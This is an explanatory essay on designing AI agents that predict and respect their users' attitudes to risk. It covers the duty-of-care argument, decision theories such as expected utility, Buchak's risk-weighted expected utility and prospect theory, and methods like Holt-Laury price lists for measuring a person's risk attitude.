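# Designing AI agents to predict and respect what their users would choose

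## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as buying things, sending messages or changing files, with little supervision. Suppose a traveller tells one to book a journey to Lisbon for under $600. The agent finds a ticket for $380 with a 45-minute connection in Frankfurt, and another for $560 with a three-hour connection. It has the destination and the budget, and it may have good figures on how often passengers miss a 45-minute connection. But the right choice depends on whether this traveller would risk missing the connection to save $180, and the agent has no information about that. Some people would take the risk, while others would pay much more than $180 to avoid running through an airport, and both could have typed the same instruction.

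One proposal for such cases is to fit the agent to its user, so that it accurately predicts what the user would choose, or at least refuse, and acts on that prediction. The proposal comes from *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three linked papers on the attitudes to risk that AI agents should have. A person's risk attitude is, roughly, how much weight they give to the worse and better possible results of an uncertain option, apart from how much they value each result. The authors wrote the papers for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. OpenAI, which sells agents and so has a stake in the conclusions, paid for the work through a grant programme for research on agents.

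### Why instructions run out

The traveller has delegated a task. In law and economics, a person who delegates is called the principal, and whoever acts for them is the agent. AI companies also use the term "principal" in their own documents. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. In the ticket case, the principal is the user. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say that delegating a task also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability to the agent, and that both sides need to be clear about roles, boundaries and intent.

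*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) applies agency law's distinction between express and implied authority to AI agents. The traveller expressly authorized a ticket to Lisbon under $600. Authority to take a risk on the connection would have to be implied by the circumstances, and it is hard to see how they imply it.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) identifies unequal information, discretion and loyalty as the areas where the ordinary economics and law of agency have trouble with AI agents. The ticket is mainly a problem of discretion, and more loyalty would not solve it, because even an agent with no interests of its own would not know which ticket to buy. Economists usually worry that a human agent has interests of their own and needs some incentive to put the principal's first. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) observes that an AI agent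 and its designer share, in principle, a single goal, but argues that the goal written into the machine often differs from the one its designer had in mind.

The traveller could have given better instructions, but only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare instructions to an AI system with contracts between people. A complete contract would settle what the agent should do in every state of the world, and economists have long accepted that nobody can write one. Their reasons apply fairly directly to the traveller. She did not think of connections when she typed the request. Even if she had, writing out a page of travel rules would have taken more effort than booking the flight herself. She may not be able to describe her tolerance for tight connections in a way that also applies to other airports. Or she may have left the point open on purpose, expecting to deal with it if it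 came up. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have far too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to specify the right behaviour for each.

People can rely on incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200. The contract doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but neither party means that the farmer must deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. Custom would also fill some of the gaps in the traveller's request. For example, no sensible assistant would book her a flight to an airport 200 miles from Lisbon. But custom gives little help with the 45-minute connection, because reasonable people differ about it. The proposal would fill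 this kind of gap with the user's own predicted choice.

Developers already expect agents to fill gaps in their instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026), a commentary on the company's published rules for its models, says agents should fill in the details of underspecified instructions while carefully limiting side effects, and acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. The October 2025 version of the rules (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask when appropriate. Asking is often the right choice, but the cheap fare may be gone before the traveller answers, and an agent that asks about everything saves her very little work.

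An agent that neither asks nor predicts still has to buy one ticket or the other, so it will act on some attitude to risk even if nobody chose that attitude. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a follow-up that Clatterbuck co-wrote, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered recent models a long series of choices between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. Most of the newest models picked whichever option had the higher average payoff, and their choices varied little with whether the stakes were game tokens, crops or medicine. The exception was Claude Opus 5, which was more cautious and varied its choices more with the scenario. The gambles were stylised, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to agents doing real tasks. If they do, an agent will usually default to the option with the higher average payoff for every user, including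 the many who would rather it did not.

### The argument from a duty of care

Clatterbuck and colleagues reach the proposal by asking what developers owe to users. Manufacturers owe their customers a duty of care. The legal model is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 British case that became the foundation of negligence claims. Under it, people must take reasonable care to avoid acts and omissions that could foreseeably injure those closely affected by them. Clatterbuck and colleagues think this reasoning holds morally as well as legally. Which harms a maker should foresee depends on what the product is for. A food company must guard against food poisoning, and a bicycle helmet maker must make sure its helmets protect the head in a crash. An AI agent is meant to make decisions in the user's place, so its developer should foresee the harms that come from those decisions, including the risks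 the agent takes.

Whether the agent harms a user by ignoring her attitude to risk depends on what counts as harm. Suppose it buys the $380 ticket for a traveller who would never have accepted a 45-minute connection, and she reaches the gate with two minutes to spare. On what Clatterbuck and colleagues call the instrumental view, a risk attitude is only a strategy for getting what one wants, and she got what she wanted, a cheap trip to Lisbon. Harm then means losing something of value, or facing danger or an unreasonable chance of loss. On the intrinsic view, her attitude to risk matters to her in its own right, and the agent harmed her by acting on an attitude she does not endorse, however well things turned out. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet and wins.

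If the intrinsic view is correct, Clatterbuck and colleagues write, the duty of care might require developers to fit the agent so carefully that it accurately predicts what the user would do. In a footnote, they add a more modest requirement, under which the agent could predict what the user would *not* do and developers could prevent it from doing those things.

At this point they support the proposal with only a sentence and a footnote, and the "might" is their word. They also note two ways an agent differs from an ordinary product sold by a maker to a customer. First, the agent stands between the developer and the harm, so the relationship is less direct than with a helmet. Second, nobody has settled how far an agent should reflect the user's attitude to risk and how far the developer's.

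Even for someone who accepts the intrinsic view, the argument gives a reason to care about what the user would endorse but does not yet show that prediction is the best way to respect it. A duty of care calls for reasonable precautions, and accurate prediction is only one precaution against unendorsed risk. A developer could instead have the agent ask before any gamble above a certain size, or let users pick from several agents whose habits are known. On the instrumental view, the argument gives hardly any reason to copy the user at all, since an agent that took better risks than its user would benefit her.

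### What the strong and weak versions demand

The strong version requires the agent to do what the user would have done. For the traveller, the agent must find the one itinerary she would have picked from everything on sale, so it needs a fairly full picture of how she weighs money, time and the risk of a night in Frankfurt against one another. It fails her if it books the tight connection against her wishes, and also if it pays $180 for a margin of safety she did not want.

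The weak version requires only that the agent do nothing the user would refuse. For each action it considers, the agent must estimate whether the user would accept it, and a reliable mechanism must block the action if the estimate is no. If the traveller would tolerate six of the itineraries, the agent may book any of them without knowing which she likes best.

The weak version is a separate proposal only if it concerns actions the agent predicts the user would refuse if asked. The footnote's phrase, "what the user would not do", is broader. Taken literally, it covers every itinerary except the one she would have chosen, and barring the agent from all of those makes the weak version the same as the strong version. It would also rule out much harmless work, such as comparing 200 fares, which she would never do herself but doesn't mind an agent doing.

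The weak version fits the duty-of-care argument better than the strong version does. That argument concerns exposing users to risks they do not endorse, and a traveller who would have accepted any of six itineraries is not harmed in this way when the agent books her second favourite. But the weak version does not require the agent to be useful, since an agent that never books anything never takes an action she would refuse. The proposal needs a separate requirement for usefulness, as well as a rule for what the agent does when it is unsure whether she would refuse.

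### Elicit, model, act

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three steps for fitting an agent to a user's risk attitude. The developer first elicits behaviour or judgements from the user about uncertain choices, then builds a model of the attitude behind those responses. Finally, the agent uses the model to choose actions the user will approve of.

A travel agent of this kind might start by asking how early the user gets to the airport and how often they miss flights. It might also offer test choices, and Clatterbuck and colleagues give one between two routes. The route with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. The route with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. A little arithmetic shows why this pair is informative:

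- long layover: 0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 16 = 15.2 hours
- short layover: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 20 = 15.2 hours

The two routes have the same average travel time, so an agent that considers only the average has no reason to prefer either. Most people would prefer one, and their choice is evidence of how they feel about variation in travel time. The agent can change the numbers and ask again to look for the point at which the user switches routes.

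Clatterbuck and colleagues focus mostly on eliciting and modelling, and regard the last step as a more practical matter. But the two versions differ at that step. The agent uses the model to select an action under the strong version, and to veto one under the weak version.

They call the whole procedure "calibration", which can be confusing because forecasters use the word differently. A forecaster's probabilities are calibrated when they match how often things happen. For example, if an agent gives each of many connections a 20% chance of being missed, passengers should miss about one in five of them. OpenAI's commentary uses the word in this sense when it lists "calibrated expression of uncertainty" among the behaviours OpenAI wants from its models. From here on, "calibrated" has only the forecaster's meaning, and "fitting" means adjusting an agent to a person.

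The traveller needs an agent that knows the odds and shares her attitude to risk. An agent that knew the odds in Frankfurt could still take a gamble she would hate, and one that shared her attitude could book the wrong ticket because it had the odds wrong. The agent's prediction of whether she would refuse an option is also a probability. Suppose 30% of all users would refuse the 45-minute connection, and the agent gives every user a 30% chance of refusing. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but it has learned nothing about any particular user. So evidence that an agent's probabilities are sound is not enough to show that it fits its user.

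### Benefit, control and predictability

Clatterbuck and colleagues take their standard for success from Gabriel and Keeling, who hold in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) that an assistant is aligned with its user when it benefits them, at their request and in the way they expect. Gabriel and Keeling add that this is only part of alignment, since the developer and the rest of society have claims too. Clatterbuck and colleagues draw three aims from the definition: the results should be good for the user, the user should have control over the agent, and the agent should be predictable.

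A proxy agent, their term for one built to decide as its user would, meets these aims in a slightly unusual way. Users benefit partly from having things done as they would do them. They have control because the agent decides as they would, rather than by giving it repeated orders. They can predict what it will do to the extent that it matches them closely and they know their own minds.

The aims can also conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the example of retirement savings. Most people are somewhat averse to risk, and a saver who approves every investment herself may well choose the safe one every time, which gives her full control but will probably leave her with less money. In figures they reproduce from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown by 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one, though the aggressive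 portfolio's maximum loss was 44%, against 14% for the conservative one. Financial advisers tend to deal with this by offering clients a few ready-made packages instead of leaving every decision to them.

A saver may be cautious about each investment and just as cautious about being poor at seventy. These two kinds of caution lead to different portfolios, so a proxy agent would have trouble knowing which one to copy. An agent that predicted each of her choices correctly could still leave her with a retirement she would have done a lot to avoid.

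Clatterbuck and colleagues set out the case for proxy agents but favoured preset agents, whose risk attitudes the developer fixes or tightly limits. Users choose a preset agent from a menu, much as they choose a pension fund. The reasons for this preference were partly technical, since the more reliable evidence about people's risk attitudes is coarse, and partly moral, since some users are reckless. They accepted that better learning methods could change the technical part of that judgement.

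## What is a risk attitude, and how can it be written down?

Whether developers copy each user's attitude to risk or sell a menu of ready-made ones, they have to write the attitude down in a form that an agent can apply. A record of what the user values and believes is not enough. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate, choosing between a popular new restaurant (A) that takes no reservations and a mediocre one (B) that does. To put numbers on the example, suppose both value a meal at A at 10, a meal at B at 4 and an evening without a table at 0, and both expect A to have a table half the time. Nate tries A and Kate books B. Their values and beliefs are the same, so an agent that knew only those could not predict that they would choose differently.

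Kate gives more weight than Nate to the chance of ending up with nothing. People can dislike risk for other reasons too. Some mind risk most when they don't know the probabilities, and some ignore very unlikely results. Clatterbuck and colleagues concentrate on Kate's kind of caution, partly because experimenters have studied it most.

### Expected utility and Buchak's alternative

A utility is a number for how much a person values a result. The standard rule for uncertain choices, expected utility (EU), averages the utilities of an option's possible results and weights each one by its probability:

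EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible results, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u(x) the utility of a result. Restaurant A scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 and B scores 4, so the rule recommends A to both diners. The score depends only on the average utility, so if every hour of travel counts the same, the short and long layovers get the same score because both average 15.2 hours.

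The philosopher Lara Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a risk function to the utilities and probabilities. Her rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), starts from a different way of doing the same sum. List the results from worst to best. The person is certain to get at least the worst one, and has some chance of getting each improvement on it. Expected utility multiplies each improvement by the chance of getting it. REU first passes that chance through the risk function r:

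REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

P₂ is the probability of doing at least as well as x₂, and so on up the list. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility.

Suppose Kate's risk function is r(p) = p². Restaurant A then scores 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5, which is less than B's 4, so she books B. With the more general form r(p) = p^k, A scores 10 × 0.5^k. This is less than 4 for any k above about 1.32, so her booking gives only a lower bound on her k.

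The rule works in the same way for money. Take a coin bet that wins $200 or loses $100, and assume that each dollar is worth the same as the last:

- EU: −100 + 0.5 × 300 = 50
- REU with r(p) = p²: −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25

Refusing the bet scores 0, so someone who maximizes expected utility takes it and someone with Kate's risk function refuses.

Buchak's own example has more possible outcomes. A man can take a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 or join a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). With the start-up, he is sure of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of gaining 3 more, a 30% chance of gaining another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of gaining a further 1.

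| Risk function | Calculation for the start-up | Score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 | 4.01 | Start-up, just |
| r(p) = p² | 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 | 3.10 | Stable job |
| r(p) = p^0.5 | 1 + 0.894 × 3 + 0.548 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 | 4.88 | Start-up |

An exponent above 1 means risk aversion, because it shrinks probabilities, as when 0.3 is squared. An exponent below 1, such as a square root, enlarges them and means a taste for risk. One sentence in the appendix by Clatterbuck and colleagues reverses this, although the appendix's worked example squares the probability and correctly gets a cautious result. A developer who followed that sentence would build risk-seeking agents for cautious users.

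### The Allais choices

Expected utility has a possible answer to Kate's booking, which is that the numbers were wrong and she values a meal at B at more than 5. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in 1953 for which no such answer works. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, from which the player draws one:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
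| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer D to C. But going from A to B means trading a 0.11 chance of $1 million for a 0.10 chance of $5 million, and so does going from C to D. Clatterbuck and colleagues mistakenly print the 0.11 as 0.01. Buchak's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), has the correct figure.

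To see why no utilities fit both preferences, write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Preferring D to C means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1). The two conclusions contradict each other, whatever the utilities are.

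REU can fit the pattern. With r(p) = p³ and utility equal to the prize in millions of dollars, the scores are:

- A: 1
- B: 0.99³ × 1 + 0.10³ × 4 ≈ 0.974
- C: 0.11³ × 1 ≈ 0.0013
- D: 0.10³ × 5 = 0.005

A beats B because B turns a certain $1 million into a 99% chance, and this risk function heavily penalizes that first departure from certainty. Neither C nor D offers a certain payoff to lose. The fit depends on the exponent, since with r(p) = p², B scores about 1.02 and beats A.

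Many people who handle risk professionally also show the Allais pattern. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of choices, with prizes that depended on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. In the first choice, 68% took a sure $25,000 over a gamble with a top prize of $75,000. In the second, which had no sure option, 77% chose the gamble that could pay $75,000. Only 53% took the sure $25,000 in the first choice and the $75,000 gamble in the second, so an agent that predicted the Allais pattern for everyone would have been wrong about nearly half of the managers.

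### Stakes, gains and losses

REU changes the weight of a result according to its probability. Weighted-linear utility (WLU) changes it according to how good the result is. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, defend it as a better account of reasonable caution. Each result x gets a weight w(x), smaller for better results, and the score is a weighted average:

WLU = [p₁w(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)u(xₙ)] ÷ [p₁w(x₁) + … + pₙw(xₙ)]

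For sums of money, Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example weight w(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + x^¼). Take an even chance of $16 or nothing, again with every dollar worth the same. The prize has a weight of 1/3 and nothing has a weight of 1, so the gamble is worth $4, a quarter of the prize. If the prize is $10,000, its weight falls to 1/11 and the gamble is worth about $833, a twelfth of the prize. Under REU with r(p) = p², the gamble would be worth a quarter of the prize in both cases. Williamson and Bottomley count this as a fault in REU, since a reasonable person may be more cautious with millions than with loose change. WLU also fits the Allais choices. With the example weight, A scores 1 and B scores 0.956, and D scores higher than C.

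They also object that REU violates a principle called betweenness, which says that someone who is indifferent between two options should also be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. Suppose Kate values a sandwich at home at 2.5, the same as her score for a trip to restaurant A. If a coin decides, she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 2.5 and a 25% chance of 10. With r(p) = p², that scores 0.75² × 2.5 + 0.25² × 7.5 ≈ 1.9, so she would prefer either option to the coin flip, which does seem odd. However, *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability* (1994) reports that violations are widespread in experiments. A rule that forbids them may therefore be good advice but a poor predictor of what people choose.

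Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory to describe how people choose, whether or not they choose well. In this theory people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. The 1992 version values a gain of x at x^a and a loss of x at −λx^b, where λ measures the extra sting of losses. It also distorts probabilities, using one curve for gains and another for losses:

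w(p) = p^c ÷ [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

For a bet with one gain and one loss, the score is the distorted probability of the gain times its value, plus the same product for the loss. For bets with more than two outcomes, the theory applies the curve to cumulative probabilities, much as REU does, but handles gains and losses separately.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated these quantities from the choices of 25 graduate students. The median estimates were 0.88 for both a and b, 2.25 for λ, and, for c, 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With those figures the coin bet scores 0.421 × 105.9 − 0.454 × 129.5 ≈ −14, so the theory predicts refusal. REU with r(p) = p² also predicts refusal, but it treats losing $100 only as the lower of two results, while this theory also counts it as a loss.

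Distorted probabilities produce a pattern that REU and expected utility do not easily reproduce. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at only $78. The median student would also pay $8 to escape a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to escape a 95% chance. Students therefore sought risk when gains were unlikely or losses were likely, and avoided it when gains were likely or losses were unlikely.

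The reference point matters just as much. Tversky and Kahneman asked the students to compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. The students wanted $62 more in winnings to make up for the extra $30 of loss. When they added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything, $29 more was enough. A rule based only on a person's total wealth has trouble explaining this difference, because $70 hardly changes anyone's total wealth.

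### Inside utility or beside it?

Economists have traditionally represented risk aversion in the utility function, without a separate function for risk. If each extra dollar is worth less to someone than the one before, a gamble with an average gain of zero is a bad deal for her, because the dollars she might win are worth less to her than the ones she might lose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a difference that expected utility theory leaves out. Two coffee drinkers both prefer one cup for certain to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys each cup equally but likes to be sure of getting some. Expected utility theory can fit both choices only by using the same kind of utility function for both drinkers, in which the second cup is worth less than the first, even though the drinker who wants to be sure of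 some coffee says she enjoys each cup equally.

A theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin poses a harder problem. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If diminishing utility fully explains this seemingly mild caution, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large.

The reasoning is short enough to follow:

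1. Her refusal means that the next $110 is worth less to her than the last $100 she already has.
2. That $100 is worth at most ten-elevenths as much as her last $110, since dollars lose value as she gets richer. So each further $110 is worth at most ten-elevenths of the $110 before it.
3. Added up without end, all possible gains are worth at most ten times her last $110.
4. Going down, each $110 is worth at least a tenth more than the one above it, so losing $1,000 costs more than 13 times her last $110.

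Nobody is that cautious. Someone who follows REU with r(p) = p² and values every dollar equally also refuses the $110 bet, but accepts the $1,000 risk once the prize passes $3,000. *On Risk and Rationality* (2014) agrees that the theorem is a reason to look beyond curved utility, but questions whether one risk function can apply to all of a person's decisions.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that the results are described too crudely. Someone who wins nothing after turning down a sure $1 million also feels regret, so that result differs from winning nothing when no prize was guaranteed. If "$0 and regret" has its own, lower utility, the Allais choices no longer contradict the theory. Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson develop this idea systematically, so that the value of a result can depend on what the person would otherwise have had.

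This explanation is plausible, and may be correct for some people. But if a theorist can add a new feeling whenever someone's choices don't fit the rule, the rule no longer excludes any choices. Adding feelings this way is especially unhelpful for prediction, because the agent would need to know about the regret before the user chose. Clatterbuck and colleagues keep risk attitudes separate from utilities, partly so that a model can show what Nate and Kate have in common. They treat this as a choice about how to represent preferences, and leave open whether people care about risk for its own sake.

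### Is it irrational to depart from expected utility?

Buchak developed REU in *Risk and Rationality*. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three responses to the Allais choices: giving up expected utility, redescribing the outcomes, or calling the people who make those choices irrational. Buchak gives up expected utility. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, points out that the popularity of the Allais choices may be irrelevant, since people can share a mistake.

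The simplest argument for expected utility, given in the textbook chapter *Risk*, is that a sensible rule should consider every result and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Buchak would agree that every result should be considered but dispute the weighting. More formal defences rest on an axiom called independence, under which tickets that pay the same in two lotteries should not affect which lottery one prefers. In the Allais table, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C.

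The most discussed objection to rules that break this axiom is that people who follow them change their minds in predictable ways. Take the person with r(p) = p³, who prefers A to B. Before the final choice, someone offers to tell her whether her ticket is in the range 1 to 11. If it is, A still pays a sure $1 million, while B now has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, which scores (10/11)³ × 5 ≈ 3.76, so she would switch to B. If her ticket is in the range 12 to 100, both options pay $1 million and she would be indifferent between them. So whatever she learns, she will be willing to hold B, although beforehand she prefers A. If she foresees this, she should pay up to about $25,700, the difference between her scores for A and B, not to be told. Someone who maximizes expected utility never has a reason to pay to avoid free information of this kind.

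Buchak argues that none of these arguments shows that only expected utility is rational. In her view, people who care more about the worse possibilities can have consistent values and reason consistently towards those values. Stefánsson (2018) reaches a related conclusion about the bet that wins $200 or loses $100. He finds that what he regards as the strongest argument against the rationality of refusing the bet depends on an assumption. People who think risk aversion can be rational should, in his view, doubt that assumption.

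The disagreement is about whether a person should judge a gamble as a whole or branch by branch. On the whole-gamble view, the person with r(p) = p³ wants a guarantee, which is worth $25,700 to her. On the branch-by-branch view, she is paying to stop herself from making a choice that she will think correct when she makes it. Independence assumes the branch-by-branch view, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks gambles should be judged as a whole.

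### What the choice of theory changes for an agent

An agent that only has to predict its user needs a rule that carries over from the choices it has seen to those it hasn't, but it doesn't need to know whether she is rational. Different rules can fit the same observed choices and still make different predictions about new ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues add a third diner, Tate, who dislikes the food at A but doesn't mind risk. Tate and Kate both book B. If A starts taking reservations, Kate will switch and Tate will stay. An agent that had recorded a low utility for A for both diners would wrongly predict that Kate stays with B.

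A change in the stakes can have the same effect. REU with r(p) = p³ and WLU with the example weight give the same answers to both Allais choices. They part company on simple coin flips:

| Choice | REU value of the flip | WLU value of the flip | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 for sure, or an even chance of $16 | $2 | $4 | REU: sure money; WLU: flip |
| $1,000 for sure, or an even chance of $10,000 | $1,250 | $833 | REU: flip; WLU: sure money |

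More questions would separate these two rules only if they were well chosen. On bets with only two results, a version of prospect theory that respects betweenness is almost impossible to tell from the usual one, according to *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries*. Estimates from small bets also may not hold for large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates come from gambles of up to $400. Applying them to the Allais choices gives B a much higher score than A, but most people choose A.

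Prospect theory also requires the agent to know the user's reference point. If the traveller expected to pay $560 for her ticket to Lisbon, the $380 fare is a gain of $180. If she expected to pay $380, the $560 fare is a loss of $180, which would weigh more than twice as much with her as a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people settle on a reference point. Wording alone can change it, so how an agent asks its user about risk will partly determine the answer. In an experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose the certain one, but when they were described in terms of deaths, 78% chose the gamble.

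REU raises a different difficulty, because its value depends on how finely the results are described. Suppose restaurant A has a good chef on half its nights, when a meal is worth 14, and a poor one on the rest, when it is worth 6. The average is still 10, and the expected utility of trying for a table is still 5. But Kate's REU falls from 2.5 to 0.5² × 6 + 0.25² × 8 = 2. Almost any result can be broken down like this, including a prize of $1 million, whose value depends on how the rest of the winner's life goes. Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise this problem against REU's treatment of the Allais choices, and Buchak (2017) responds in *Replies to Commentators*. Two AI agents with the same risk function could therefore act differently because one describes the evening in more detail.

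An agent that works in stages can also change its mind partway through. If it copied the person with r(p) = p³ and applied her rule again at every step, it could end up with B, which she had rejected at the start. To follow her original preference, it would have to stick to a plan even after learning something that made her rule favour switching.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that no existing theory should serve as the ground truth for an agent. Experiments count against expected utility theory as a description of how people choose, but researchers have not settled on a replacement. Different people seem to follow different rules, and the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Prospect theory has enough adjustable parameters to fit many patterns of choice, but that flexibility also means it can fit the noise in one person's answers. Clatterbuck and colleagues expect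 an agent to do better if it learns from a user's behaviour without assuming a fixed theory.

That seems right for an agent with thousands of its user's decisions to learn from. But an agent that has seen the traveller book four flights still has to assume something about how her choices at $180 relate to her choices at $18,000, even if its designers leave the theory out.

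## Can a person's attitude to risk be measured well enough to copy?

With only four bookings as evidence, the developer will want to ask the traveller something or find evidence elsewhere. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss six ways to do this. Three present her with gambles, using a price list, randomly chosen pairs or an ordered menu. The other three use her own description of herself, records of her past decisions, and data on how other people behave.

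A proxy agent needs a method of measuring its user's attitude to risk that is both reliable and valid. A reliable method gives the same result when repeated, and a valid one measures the user's attitude to risk rather than something else, such as skill at arithmetic.

### Choosing between gambles

*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) introduced the best-known price list, which has ten rows. In each row, the person chooses between Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the higher prize is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. Nearly everyone should start with A, the safer option, and everyone should end with B. The row where a person switches shows how cautious they are.

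To turn that row into a number, Holt and Laury use a utility function with one adjustable quantity, r:

u(x) = x^(1−r) ÷ (1−r)

This r is a single number and has nothing to do with Buchak's risk function r(p). At r = 0 every dollar counts the same, and a positive r means risk aversion. At r = 0.5, utility is twice the square root of the money. Six of the ten rows show how the list works:

| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average payoff, A / B | Expected utility if r = 0.5, A / B |
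|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 / $0.48 | 2.56 / 0.96 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 / $1.60 | 2.65 / 1.95 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 / $1.98 | 2.68 / 2.28 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 / $2.35 | 2.71 / 2.61 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 / $2.73 | 2.74 / 2.94 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 / $3.85 | 2.83 / 3.92 |

A risk-neutral person compares the average payoffs, so she picks A four times and switches to B in row 5. Someone with r = 0.5 picks A six times and switches in row 7. Picking A six times is consistent with any r between about 0.41, where row 6 is a tie, and 0.68, where row 7 is a tie.

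Even this range depends on the theory used to derive it. Kate, who squares probabilities and values every dollar equally, also makes exactly six safe choices, so a developer who had only the price lists could not distinguish her from the person with r = 0.5. Yet the two would choose differently between $200 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $400. The person with r = 0.5 values the gamble at $225 and takes it, while Kate values it at $100 + 0.25 × $300 = $175 and refuses.

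People also make mistakes. On the first list, 28 of Holt and Laury's 212 participants went back to A after choosing B, which no value of r can explain. *The predictive power of risk elicitation tasks* (Garagnani, 2023) reports two online experiments with about 400 people each, in which 32% and 28% switched more than once. Researchers usually deal with this by counting the safe choices wherever they fall, but someone who ticks boxes at random will average five safe choices and so look slightly risk-averse. In most other tasks, random choices make people look risk-seeking instead, according to the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022).

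Holt and Laury allow for mistakes by treating each answer as a matter of probability:

chance of choosing A = U_A^(1/µ) ÷ [U_A^(1/µ) + U_B^(1/µ)]

U_A and U_B are the expected utilities of the two options, and µ is the amount of noise. At µ = 0.1, a value they use for illustration, the person with r = 0.5 picks A in row 6 only 59% of the time. This makes the method awkward, because people answer least consistently in the rows near the switching point, which give the most information about r.

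Random lottery pairs need a rule of this kind from the start. The user sees two bets at a time and picks one, which is easy to understand and takes little effort. But the answers have no switching point, so the developer has to search for the r that makes them most likely. A few answers leave a wide range of possible values for r. The agent can narrow that range faster by choosing each new pair based on earlier answers, or by starting from figures for the whole population.

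With an ordered menu, the user picks a favourite from several bets, such as a 10% chance of $100, an even chance of $10 or $1, or $4 for certain. In one version, people imagine winning €100,000 and say how much they would put into an asset that is equally likely to double or halve in value. The asset gains 25% on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything. Travel websites show a few recommended flights at the top of the page, and Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest an agent could choose those flights to learn as much as possible from the user's pick.

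A single answer is a coarse measurement, though, and people often choose round numbers. Garagnani gave participants money they could invest, with an even chance of getting back 2.5 times the stake or nothing. More than a third invested exactly none, half or all of the money.

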